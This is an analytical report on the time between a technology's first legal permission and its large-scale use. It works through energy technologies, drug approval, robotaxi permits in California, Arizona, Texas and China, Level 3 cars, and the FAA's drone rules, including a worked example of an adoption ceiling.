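# From first legal permission to large-scale use: adoption lags and the forecasting errors they cause

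## What first permission allows, and the forecasting error it invites

Many new technologies need a regulator's permission before anyone may use them in public. A taxi company cannot send out driverless cars until an authority allows it, and a hospital cannot treat patients with a new gene therapy until a drug agency agrees. Forecasters often read that first permission, which is a public event with a date, as a sign that wide use is near. Sometimes they are right, but some technologies reach everyday use only decades after their first legal use, and others never do.

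In this report, *first permission* is the earliest legal act that lets anyone use a technology in the real world, however narrow its conditions. *First demonstration* is the earliest public proof that the technology works. Either can come first. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a talk in 1987 that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich, long before any authority licensed a driverless taxi. A drug company, by contrast, needs permission for a clinical trial before it can show that its drug works in people. *Scaled deployment* is use that reaches a stated share of a stated market, with 1% and 10% as the default shares. The *adoption lag* is the time from first permission to scaled deployment, and a quoted lag means little without both dates.

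### How the dates and the market change the lag

Some of the most careful work on where to start and stop measuring comes from research on energy technology. These studies measure from an invention or a first sale, not from legal permission, so their figures are not strictly adoption lags, but they show how much the result depends on the start and end points. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, followed 16 technologies, from steam engines to electric bicycles, through the early years before a mass market. They prefer to measure from when a product first goes into continuing commercial production to when 2.5% of potential users have it, which gives an average of 22 years. With the earliest start and the latest end among their indicators, the average for the same 16 technologies is 75 years.

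Wind power took 15 years or 115, depending on whether the count starts with continuous commercial production in Denmark or with the first applications, which came almost a century earlier, in the 1890s. The date of invention is also unsettled. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) put it at 1957 in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* The two studies also both cover the American car, for which there are four different figures.

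| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First continuing commercial production | 2.5% of potential users | 23 | Bento and Wilson |
| First commercial sale | 20% of the peak number of cars in use | 46 | Gross and colleagues |
| Invention (1885) | 20% of the peak number of cars in use | 69 | Gross and colleagues |
| Earliest start indicator | Latest end indicator | 82 | Bento and Wilson |

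The end point is harder to choose. Gross and colleagues found definitions of wide use ranging from 1% to 50% of a market and concluded that the field had no agreed definition. They set their own mark at 20% of peak use. For a product that is still spreading, they treat the current number in use as the peak, so the lag they record can grow later as that number rises and raises the 20% mark.

The measured lag also depends on which market is used. According to Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020), the International Energy Agency counts the years from the first prototype to 1% of the market in whichever country moves first, and gets figures from 18 to more than 100. Using the world market would lengthen each figure or leave it the same. Similarly, a taxi service could pass 1% of rides in its home city years before it reached 1% of rides nationally.

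The choice of technologies also affects the estimated lag. Gross and colleagues deliberately picked 13 successes, with a median of 32 years from invention to wide use. A forecaster who uses those 13 as a *reference class*, the set of past cases that supplies a starting estimate, learns how long adoption took for technologies that reached wide use. Technologies still on their way there when a study ends are *censored*, meaning researchers know only that their lag exceeds some length. Leaving them out makes the typical lag look too short.

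### Forms of permission, from narrow to broad

The word "legalisation" suggests *binary permission*, the modelling assumption that the law either forbids a technology or fully allows it. In some fields this is close to official practice. *Adaptive licensing* (2012) describes traditional drug approval as a set of binary decisions, in which an experimental treatment becomes a fully vetted one at the moment of licensing. Slides from the European Medicines Agency label that point "The Magic Moment". Only six of the 69 new active substances the agency counted for 2009 to 2011 took the intermediate route of conditional authorisation.

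*Graded permission* can be widened or narrowed by place, operator, use, volume and degree of human supervision. *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (Eichler, Baird and colleagues, 2015) proposed such a scheme for medicines. A company would first show benefit in a small, well-defined patient group, and regulators would then widen or restrict the approved group as data came in. Insurers would plan their decisions alongside this process.

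The usual forms, roughly from narrow to broad, are these:

1. An exemption leaves the rule in force and excuses particular people from it. In the early 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration created one for cancer, so that desperately ill patients could take promising drugs before approval, as Halm and Gelijns (1991), in *An Introduction to the Changing Economics of Technological Innovation in Medicine*, recount.
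2. A supervised test lets a developer run the technology to collect evidence while someone watches who can stop it. Clinical trials belong here, and so do self-driving cars with a safety driver at the wheel.
3. A regulatory sandbox suspends some rules for a named firm, for a limited time and under monitoring. In the OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit*, which deals with financial products, the firm tests its product on real consumers. The EU's AI Act has a version for AI systems that also covers development and training, again "for a limited time under regulatory supervision", in the wording that the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reproduces.
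4. A pilot is a programme that a government sets up with chosen participants, often to learn what a permanent rule should contain. The OECD's *The role of sandboxes in promoting flexibility and innovation* (2020) includes an American one for drones.
5. A licence for one operator lets a single company serve the public, usually within limits on area, hours or fleet size.
6. A general rule lets anyone who meets published conditions go ahead.
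7. Permission with payment adds *coverage*, an insurer's agreement to pay, which is separate from legal approval.

These kinds of permission overlap. *Regulatory sandboxes can facilitate experimentation in artificial intelligence* classes the sandbox as a form of waiver, which makes it similar to an exemption. A generous licence for one large company could also open up more demand than a general rule with many conditions.

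The step from the sixth form to the seventh is easy to overlook outside medicine. Halm and Gelijns describe how payment by Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, affected the use of two legal treatments. Medicare placed cochlear implants in a payment category that covered only a fraction of the device's cost. Too few patients got them, and developers of improved versions could not attract venture capital. It placed coronary angioplasty, a procedure for opening narrowed heart arteries, in a category that paid hospitals much more than the procedure cost, which encouraged them to adopt it. Use can also come before the licence. Around 1990, roughly half of chemotherapy regimens used drugs for purposes that their official labels did not mention.

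### An adoption ceiling, worked through

Under graded permission, it helps to ask how much demand the law leaves open. The *adoption ceiling* is the largest share of total demand that current law and payment rules allow anyone to serve.

Suppose a regulator lets a company run driverless taxis in one city, at night only. The city accounts for 2% of the country's ride demand, and passengers there take 15% of their rides during the permitted hours. The company could serve at most 2% × 15%, or 0.3%, of national demand, and only if it won every night-time ride in the city. If it won half of them, it would serve 0.15%.

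Residents of that city would see driverless taxis everywhere after dark, and a reporter could truthfully write that they had taken over the night trade. Yet the company could not reach even 1% nationally, however capable or numerous its cars were. If it were allowed to run around the clock, its maximum national share would rise to 2%, so it could reach 1% by winning half the city. To reach 10%, it would need to run at all hours in five such cities, with no competing drivers.

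People underestimate the combined effect of restrictions because each one sounds mild on its own. The shares of trips that each restriction still allows multiply together, so a further rule that kept the taxis away from a fifth of the remaining trips (those to the airport, say) would bring 0.3% down to 0.24%.

### The inference and its four hidden premises

The usual argument, that something will soon be everywhere because the regulator has allowed it, relies on four premises that people rarely state.

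1. The permission covers most demand. The night-time taxi permit, with its ceiling of 0.3%, falls far short of that.
2. Law was the *binding constraint*, the obstacle whose removal would raise use now, as opposed to obstacles that would matter only later. This can be true. After a 15-year moratorium on gas-fired generation in the UK, a new type of gas turbine reached wide use there in five years, by the reckoning of Gross and colleagues. For cochlear implants the binding constraint was money.
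3. Supply can grow quickly. Brooks calls it a mistake to think that supply chains, deployment and customer support "will just happen". He grants that software costs nothing to copy, and still puts its usual time to scale at 20 years or more. He argues from long experience and a handful of examples, so the figure is an informed opinion.
4. The permission will last. Sandboxes expire by design, and a regulator that can widen a licence in steps can usually narrow it again, for instance after an accident.

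If a forecaster finds each of the four premises 70% likely and treats them as independent, the chance that all four hold is about 24%. That is probably too low, because a government that writes a general rule is also less likely to withdraw it. Even so, the four premises together can be much less likely than any one of them.

When all four premises hold, the inference is sound, and a forecaster who dismisses it out of habit will be wrong. The histories of robotaxis, drones, telemedicine, gene therapies and medical AI test each premise, as do the cases in which researchers could observe what happened after a legislature lifted a restriction.

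### Why the news favours firsts

The inference is appealing partly because of what newspapers print. In *The Structure of Foreign News*, Galtung and Ruge (1965) argued that an event becomes news more easily when it fits between two issues of the paper. They wrote that the building of a dam goes unnoticed but its inauguration does not. They thought clear events and rare events also become news more easily. A first permit meets all three conditions, while a fleet's growth from 400 vehicles to 450 meets none. An official signs the permit on a particular day, its meaning seems plain, and by definition it has no precedent.

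Galtung and Ruge reasoned from the psychology of perception and said they had no observations of journalists at work. Later research covers some of what happens in newsrooms. Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, review studies in which surprise, scale and being first with a story all help an item get into print. In these studies, hard-pressed journalists also take up well-prepared press releases, which a company with a new permit has every reason to write.

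The best measurement of press bias towards firsts comes from medicine. Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, checked the press coverage of 4,723 studies that linked some factor to a disease. Newspapers covered 13.1% of the initial studies on a question and 2.4% of the later ones. They published 234 articles about 35 initial studies that did not hold up, but only four articles reporting a refutation. The bias almost vanished for studies of lifestyle risks such as smoking, perhaps because readers can act on them at any time. Disease research is only an analogy for permits, but a similar bias there would mean that readers hear about many first permits and very little about what became of them.

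### The S-shaped curve and takeoff

Use of a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. It stays low for a long while, then climbs steeply, and finally levels off as most people who want the technology come to have it. *Takeoff* is the first bend in the curve, where slow early growth becomes fast.

Gross and colleagues review several explanations for the shape. News of a product may spread from people who have it to people who don't. Buyers may copy one another, which is the idea behind an equation that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. Or firms may differ in their aims and skills, so that the technology suits some of them years before others. The flat part at the start can be very long. Bento and Wilson cite a study of 30 American product innovations that took an average of 30 years to get from invention to market and another 14 for sales to take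 off.

A slow start is therefore poor evidence of a slow future. A service that starts with 0.01% of its market and doubles its share every year has only 0.08% after three years, which looks flat on an ordinary chart. It passes 1% during the seventh year and reaches about 10% after ten. A forecaster would be wrong to expect wide use by year two, but also wrong to conclude from the 0.32% share in year five that nothing is happening.

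When permission sets an adoption ceiling below demand, the curve levels off at that ceiling. The night-time taxi company could go through a complete S-curve, with a slow start, a takeoff and a plateau, while staying below 0.3% of national rides. To outsiders, the plateau would look like a lack of customers. If the regulator then allowed daytime rides, growth could resume at once, because the company would already have cars and staff and the public would already be familiar with the service.

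## Robotaxis: from the first licence to service in many cities

Driverless taxis are the closest real match to the night-time taxi company imagined earlier. For more than a decade, regulators have expanded and restricted their permission by city, hour, road type and degree of supervision. The public record is unusually good because California makes operators report their trips every quarter. Most of the American record concerns Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project and is now owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

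### From a Nevada test licence to driverless rides in Phoenix

Nevada passed the first American law on self-driving cars in June 2011. The law required the state's motor vehicle department to write rules, and in May 2012 the department issued the first licence under them to Google, to test a modified Toyota Prius with people on board who could take over. The lags below are measured from that licence, which is treated as the first permission. Google had disclosed in October 2010 that its cars had covered 140,000 miles, mostly in California, where no law yet mentioned self-driving cars.

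Arizona relied on short orders from its governor rather than a sequence of permits like the one California was building. In December 2018 Waymo began charging a few hundred invited customers for rides in the suburbs of Phoenix, usually with an employee behind the wheel. In October 2020 it began offering the general public there rides with nobody in the driver's seat. This was eight years and five months after the Nevada licence, and the service covered a small part of one metropolitan region.

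### California's permits and the evidence behind them

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it and charge them. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) traces the DMV's side from a law in 2012 through rules for tests with a driver in 2014 to rules for driverless testing and public use in April 2018. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a letter approving Waymo's latest expansion, sets out the commission's requirements.

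| Permit | Agency | What it allows | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Tests on public roads with an employee ready to take over | Insurance, trained drivers with clean records, yearly reports of how often the self-driving system disengaged |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Tests with nobody inside | A link to a remote operator, a plan for dealing with police, notice to local authorities |
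| Deployment | DMV | Use by the public under stated conditions of place, road and weather | Certification that the car can obey traffic law, and no "unreasonable risk" in the DMV's judgement |
| Pilot, with or without a driver | Commission | Free passenger rides | A DMV testing permit and regular trip reports |
| Driverless deployment | Commission | Paid rides with no driver | A DMV deployment permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan |

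The safety plan covers things like how a passenger reaches a human during the ride, how a blind passenger finds the right car, and what the company does about a hostile person outside the car. It has little to do with how well the car drives, which is the DMV's concern. The DMV's test is also loose because, as Inside Global Tech notes, the current rules don't define "unreasonable risk".

Waymo took nearly five years to get from its first driverless-testing permit to permission to charge for rides. It received the testing permit, the state's first, in October 2018 (Hawkins 2018, *Waymo gets the green light to test fully driverless cars in California*). By November 2022 it could give the public free driverless rides in San Francisco (Roth 2022), and it could charge for them from 10 August 2023. Part of the delay was legal, because the commission did not create a paid driverless permit until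 November 2020. But Waymo, which also needed the DMV's approval, did not apply until December 2022, and the commission then took eight months to answer. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had received a paid permit in June 2022 for night-time rides in part of San Francisco.

Each later expansion needed both agencies again:

| DMV approval | Application to the commission | Commission approval | Days between the two approvals |
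|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 50 |
| 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 63 |
| 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 266 |

Waymo took 68 of the 266 days to apply. When the DMV announced the November 2025 expansion, CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reported that Waymo could "now operate" across most of Southern California, but paid rides in the new areas were still nine months away.

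Similar confusion surrounds the other operators. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026) describes a week in August 2026 when only Waymo ran a paid robotaxi service in California, but news coverage made it seem that there were several. Amazon's Zoox had just begun to charge passengers in Las Vegas. Tesla's cars in the Bay Area had an employee in the driver's seat and operated under the kind of permit that a limousine company holds.

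### Cruise and the withdrawal of permission

In August 2023 the commission approved Waymo's paid service and, on the same day, let Cruise expand to commercial operations at all hours. Within days Cruise cars had frozen at junctions, blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke the permit, so it negotiated with Cruise, which voluntarily halved its fleet.

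On 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits later that month, after claims that the company had shown officials the video only up to the first stop. Cruise never got them back, and General Motors announced in 2024 that it would stop funding the service. A forecast of wide use based on the August approvals would have been right about only one of the two companies.

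New DMV rules of April 2026 gave officials finer controls, including powers to cut a company's fleet, area or hours, bar it from a type of road, or order a human back into the car. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame. Six days later the DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in every other market too. Its city-street service continued, whereas Cruise had lost its whole driverless business at once.

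### Rides, cars and cities

Waymo publishes its national ride total in round numbers, at times it chooses. Oh's *Waymos now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* gives 50,000 rides a week for May 2024 and 500,000 for March 2026, with a fleet that had passed 3,000 cars in December 2025. Quartz reported 100,000 rides a week in August 2024, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* gives 250,000 for April 2025. Weekly rides grew fivefold in the first eleven months and doubled in the next eleven.

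Since then the company has disclosed less. In November 2026 its spokesperson still gave the figure as "more than half a million" trips a week. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, notes that Alphabet gave no weekly figure in its July or October results calls. It estimates the number at between 550,000 and 700,000, partly because the cars' weekly driverless mileage had risen by about half since spring.

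The California filings are a reason for caution about that inference. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that Waymo drove 18% more miles in the state in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. Nearly 48% of the miles had no passenger aboard. Still, Waymo gave a record 1.53 million rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, which was 50% more than a year earlier.

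The same filings show how quickly a growth rate can go out of date. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* reports 13.8 million trips in California from August 2023 to December 2025, with growth averaging 15% a month, or a doubling every five months. If that pace had continued, there would have been more than 4 million rides in California in September 2026, well over twice the actual number. But a forecaster who expected in late 2023 that the service would stay small would have made a far larger error.

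*Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo served 15 American cities by late October 2026. Recall filings in November covered 4,488 vehicles. Some estimates of its size are too high. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reaches the figure in its title by assuming that the San Francisco area alone accounted for 1.4 million rides a month, but that is about what all of California recorded in June, when Waymo also had more than 900 cars in Los Angeles. Scaling up California's total by the state's share of the fleet gives about 2.5 million rides a month, or about 570,000 a week, in line with what the company says.

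### How much of the market that is

No agency publishes a full count of American ride-hailing trips, so the total has to be estimated. Lyft reported 828 million rides in 2024, nearly all of them in the United States, and has between a quarter and a third of the market. That implies 48 to 64 million trips a week across all companies. Half a million robotaxi rides a week would be 0.8% to 1% of that total, and 700,000 would be 1.1% to 1.5%. The market has grown since 2024, which moves the true share towards the lower figures.

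Waymo's half a million weekly trips equal roughly one in every 8,400 American vehicle trips. The federal household travel survey of 2017 estimated the national total at about 220 billion a year, or 4.2 billion a week.

By contrast, the market-data firm YipitData estimated that Waymo had 22% of ride-hailing trips within its San Francisco service area in November 2024, about the same share as Lyft.

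| Market | Lag to 1% | Lag to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing in Waymo's San Francisco service area | At most 12.5 years (reached by November 2024) | At most 12.5 years (reached by November 2024) |
| US ride-hailing | About 14.5 years (at or near the threshold in November 2026) | Not reached |
| US car trips | Not reached | Not reached |

Both San Francisco lags fall to 15 months or less if measured from August 2023, when California approved paid driverless rides. Most of the technical work was done by then, so the approval was a much better sign of imminent local use than the Nevada licence had been. It was still little help in predicting the national market. Serving 10% of American ride-hailing would take roughly 30,000 to 40,000 cars at the early 2026 rate of about 24 rides per car per day.

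### What held the service back

For most of the 2010s, the main limit on robotaxis was how well they could drive. Arizona's governor had explicitly allowed cars with nobody inside by March 2018, yet Waymo kept employees in most of the cars that paying customers used until 2020. In California, as many as 58 companies at once held permits to test with a driver. Only six have received a permit to test without one, and three a permit to put driverless cars into public use. Some of the 58 were carmakers and parts suppliers that never planned a taxi service, but the drop is still steep, and regulators had not refused most of the 58 a permit to test without a driver.

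Rare situations were the hard part. In 2021 a test car belonging to Pony.ai, a Chinese-American company, hit a traffic sign after a tiny rounding error made its software misjudge the car's position and shut down. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights and left Waymo cars stopped in the road. Construction zones still caused problems a year later.

Safety is also slow to prove because fatal crashes are rare. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death (three divided by the death rate). Waymo (2026) put its total at 270 million autonomous miles in September 2026. Evidence about injuries builds up much sooner because they are far more common than deaths. California never required statistical proof about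 deaths. Its 2026 rules require 50,000 test miles at each stage for an ordinary car and "a structured safety case", as quoted in California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would finish one stage in ten days. Companies seem to have taken much longer to judge their cars safe enough than any mileage rule required.

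Each new city then adds its own delay. Waymo said it would map the streets and run tests with specialist drivers at the wheel before launching in Germany, as Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported. This work can take only months, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*, but much longer where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. A launch also covers only part of a city. In September 2026, Waymo served about 50 square miles each in Dallas, Houston, San Diego and Tampa.

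Vehicle supply is harder to judge. Waymo long relied on a converted Jaguar, and ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) reports only about 300 of its newer, cheaper Ojai vans in commercial service in August 2026. A national service would need many times that number of vehicles. But cars do not seem to have been scarce in California, where Waymo fulfilled about 95% of ride requests throughout 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. That figure probably overstates how much of the demand Waymo met, because people who closed the app after seeing a long wait or a high price may never have made a request. Still, the jump in empty miles in the summer of 2026 is also consistent with a fleet growing faster than ridership. Zoox's supply limit is partly legal, since the federal exemption for its purpose-built vehicle covers at most 2,500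 a year.

Cost also limits expansion. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which contains Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Driverless cars still need paid staff. Waymo's remote staff helped its Californian cars 161,824 times that quarter, about four times for every 100 rides, and the need for help rose with miles driven, including empty ones. A company that loses money on this scale can expand only as fast as investors and lenders will fund it. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October.

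Local law mattered less in California than one might expect from the number of permits. San Diego's transit authority protested against the 2026 expansion, arguing that cities should have a say and that the taxi trade would suffer. Staff at California's commission rejected the protest because state policy had already settled both points and an application to expand was not the place to reopen them. San Diego's riders got their service about two and a half weeks after the approval, but Waymo's own timetable probably set the date. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that Denver and Tampa opened at the same time, and neither had been waiting for the commission. Holt (2026), in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*, had grouped all three in July as places where Waymo was about to remove its human supervisors.

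The August approval covered about 40,000 square miles and 25 million residents. By September Waymo was serving roughly 500 square miles of California, a little over 1% of the area open to it, so permission to serve a larger area would have added few rides that autumn. The freeway ban, by contrast, closed roads that Waymo was already using. After the earlier freeway pause began in May, Waymo's Californian rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, and recovered once freeway access returned. Other things changed over the summer too, so the pause may not account for all of the fall.

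### Did permissive states scale sooner?

Phoenix, Arizona, had public driverless rides almost three years before San Francisco had paid ones. But by August 2024, a year after California's approval, San Francisco was already the city that "serves the most trips", according to a Waymo spokesperson in a news report quoted by Human Progress. By September 2026 the San Francisco area had more than 1,200 Waymo cars, while Phoenix had just over 500 spread over a slightly larger area.

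Texas shows the lag between legal permission and use even more clearly. A 2017 state law allowed driverless cars and barred cities from making their own rules, but Waymo's public service in Austin, offered through Uber, did not start until March 2025. Eighteen months later, Waymo had about 300 cars in Austin, 100 in Dallas and just over 50 in Houston. Nevada was the first to legislate, and fifteen years later, in August 2026, its transport authority granted Waymo, Tesla and an Uber subsidiary permits for paid driverless service in Las Vegas.

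Permissive law therefore seems to have led to an earlier start but not to earlier large-scale service. Dense, wealthy cities with expensive taxis offered more rides per car, and Waymo accepted California's slower process to reach them. This comparison covers only a few cities, all chosen by one company, so it can't isolate the effect of law. Waymo also learned to run a driverless service in Phoenix, which may have sped up its growth in San Francisco. Permissive states can also withdraw permission, as Arizona's governor did in March 2018 when he suspended Uber's tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

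Permissive laws in other states made a visible difference for self-driving lorries, but much less for robotaxis. California's rules kept self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds off its roads until April 2026, and by then, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, the state had "lost considerable ground" to Texas and Arizona. California did allow robotaxis, though through a slow series of permits, and it was a very attractive market for them.

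### China's services

Chinese cities have also widened permission in steps. Within designated zones, they have typically let companies move the safety employee out of the driver's seat, then out of the car. In August 2022 Baidu, the search company, received permits for paid rides with no employee in the car in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. By October 2025, a little over three years later, its Apollo Go service was giving more than 250,000 driverless rides a week. Waymo took four and a half years to reach the same volume after opening driverless rides to the public in Phoenix.

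Baidu's purpose-built car cost less than $30,000, far below the usual estimates for Waymo's converted Jaguars, and several city governments wanted the service. Those advantages may explain the somewhat faster growth, but they did not produce wide national use. Chinese ride-hailing platforms handle about 900 million orders a month, so Apollo Go's share in late 2025 was a little over 0.1%, smaller than Waymo's share of the American market. China's ride-hailing market is several times larger than America's, and low driver pay makes it harder for a driverless car to compete on price.

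### Private cars approved to drive themselves

A conditionally self-driving (Level 3) car drives itself in defined circumstances. The driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car signals. Japan's transport ministry approved the first such car for sale, a version of the Honda Legend, in November 2020. Honda made 100 and offered them from March 2021, on lease only. Japanese buyers take around four million new cars a year, so 100 cars is equivalent to fewer than one in 30,000 of a year's sales.

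Germany changed its traffic law for Level 3 cars in 2017, but no manufacturer had an approved system until Mercedes-Benz did in December 2021. Mercedes began selling it in May 2022 as an option costing several thousand euros on two of its most expensive models. It worked in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The authorities raised the limit to 95 in December 2024, but Mercedes left the feature out of its revised S-Class at the start of 2026. In California, any manufacturer that qualifies can get a permit for a Level 3 car, but only one company holds one.

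Both approvals limited adoption because they covered only slow motorway traffic in a few luxury models. Demand was weak even within those limits. Buyers paid a large sum to look away from the road in traffic jams but still had to stay awake in the driver's seat, and much cheaper driver-assistance systems already steered and braked at higher speeds. A robotaxi drives its passenger for the whole journey, whereas these cars drove their owners for only part of it. Wider permission would have helped Mercedes only if its system could also have driven safely on more roads and at higher speeds.

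## Drones: exemptions, certificates and the wait for a general rule

US law allowed commercial drone photography years before drone delivery, and photography spread much sooner. In 2012 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, to integrate drones with other aircraft. The agency took a "phased, incremental approach", according to its *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*.

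| Date | Step | What became lawful | What stayed blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Case-by-case exemptions | Filming, surveying and inspection by named applicants | The same work by anyone without an exemption |
| August 2016 | Part 107, a general rule for small drones | Commercial flights within the pilot's sight, after a written test | Flights beyond sight |
| From August 2016 | Waivers of Part 107 | Inspection beyond sight by named applicants | Paid delivery beyond sight |
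| April 2019 | Wing's first air-carrier certificate | Paid delivery by one named pilot, one flight at a time | Several flights at once |
| September and October 2019 | Standard certificates for UPS and Wing | Deliveries with many pilots on authorised routes | One pilot overseeing several drones |
| From 2023 | Wider exemptions for certificate holders | Delivery without observers on the ground, and later many drones per pilot | Delivery beyond sight by companies without a certificate |
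| Proposed August 2025 | Part 108, a general rule for flight beyond sight | Nothing yet | Routine flight beyond sight without individual approval |

### Why photography grew first

The FAA granted the first exemptions to six film and television companies. Every later applicant also had to petition the agency, which had granted more than 4,000 exemptions by 16 March 2016 (Rattigan, 2016, *FAA 2016 to 2036 Aerospace Forecast released*).

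Part 107 then opened the same work to anyone who passed a test and flew a drone of less than 55 pounds within sight. By the end of 2018, more than 100,000 people held the new pilot certificate. That count can't be compared directly with the number of exemptions, and it doesn't show how often certificate holders fly. Still, almost none of the growth can have come from delivery. The within-sight rule is less of a limit for photographers and roof inspectors, who usually stand close to the job. A 2021 amendment allowed some flights over people and at night, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

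The line-of-sight condition kept the potential adoption of drone delivery close to zero. Part 107 allowed paid delivery within a state, but the pilot had to keep the drone in sight, so customers had to be almost within walking distance. Gayed (2026), in *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule*, an investment newsletter, describes the result as "a short-range camera rig".

The FAA could waive the requirement to keep the drone in sight for inspection flights. Southern Company, a utility, flies drones beyond sight to help manage 29,000 miles of power lines, according to NBAA (2025), a business-aviation association. But Part 107 barred the agency from granting such a waiver to anyone carrying other people's goods for pay. Delivery companies had to use Part 135, the rules for charter airlines and air taxis, which FAA (2023) described to Congress as "the only path" for that business.

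### Delivery under airline rules

The first permission for paid drone delivery beyond the pilot's sight was a certificate that Wing, a sister company of Waymo, received in April 2019. It covered a single named pilot and one flight at a time, according to the law firm Wiley in *UAS Drone Delivery Gets Off the Ground*. The parcel company UPS received a broader certificate that September and flew medical supplies across a hospital campus in North Carolina. UPS could use as many pilots and routes as the FAA would authorise, but each drone in the air still needed its own pilot.

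Amazon followed in August 2020, Zipline in June 2022 and Causey, which flies for the delivery company Flytrex, in January 2023. By November 2026 there were seven certified delivery operators, according to Gayed. Each had gone through all five phases of airline certification and obtained exemptions from rules that made no sense for a drone, such as the requirement for a two-way radio on board.

A certificate did not let an operator deliver anywhere in the country either. The FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* describes separate airspace authorisations and environmental reviews. The agency has completed more than 20 environmental assessments of individual delivery proposals and found no significant impact in any of them. The reviews therefore seem to have delayed operators without stopping them.

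The most valuable later change let each pilot supervise more drones. In 2023 the FAA issued a series of exemptions for flights beyond the pilot's sight (FLYING, *Zipline Drone Delivery Secures Latest BVLOS Approval in Wave of FAA Exemptions*). Zipline's chief executive says in an investor's podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Inside Zipline’s Autonomous System*, that the company's American permission began with one drone per pilot and widened to three, six, 20, 40 and then 100. If a pilot costs $50 an hour and each drone makes four deliveries in that time, supervision costs $12.50 per delivery with one drone, about 63 cents with 20 and about 13 cents with 100. The trade site DroneXL (2026) credits approvals of this kind for much of the growth in 2026.

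### The rule for flight beyond sight

The proposed Part 108 would let operators fly drones beyond the pilot's line of sight under published conditions. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects it to replace case-by-case waivers and apply alongside Part 107. It would make the operating company, rather than an individual pilot, mainly responsible for safety. The company's duties would include training programmes, detailed records, cybersecurity measures and government security checks on some staff (DLA Piper, 2025).

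An official committee had recommended such a rule in March 2022. Congress then required a proposal by September 2024, but the FAA missed that deadline, and the White House returned a draft when President Biden left office, as FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* recounts. In June 2025 President Trump ordered a proposal within 30 days and a final rule within 240. The proposal appeared on 7 August 2025, a month late, and the FAA also missed the February 2026 deadline for the final rule.

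Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, found that the final version of the rule was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, where it had been since 10 July. Congress has set a further deadline of 7 December. Forecasts based on the official timetable would have been wrong three times. DroneXL (2026) criticised news coverage in June for "treating a contested rulemaking as a countdown clock".

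Much of the dispute is about who must give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a delivery drone, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. Pilots of small aircraft without transmitters would have a new duty to avoid drones, which are hard to see. The FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal in January 2026.

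Meanwhile, the FAA kept granting individual permissions. In November 2026 it authorised Skyways to fly cargo from Shell's base on the Louisiana coast to an offshore platform, the agency's first approval for a long-range offshore flight of this kind.

### How many deliveries, and out of how many

Walmart accounts for much of the American volume, although other companies fly the drones. Walmart (2023) reported drone delivery from 36 stores in seven states. The retailer later dropped DroneUp, one of its early operators (Fortune, 2025), and announced an expansion with Wing to five more cities (Walmart, 2025). Walmart (2026) reported 66 stores in only four states. These stores had averaged about 15,000 deliveries each since the service began, compared with fewer than 300 for the stores in the 2023 report.

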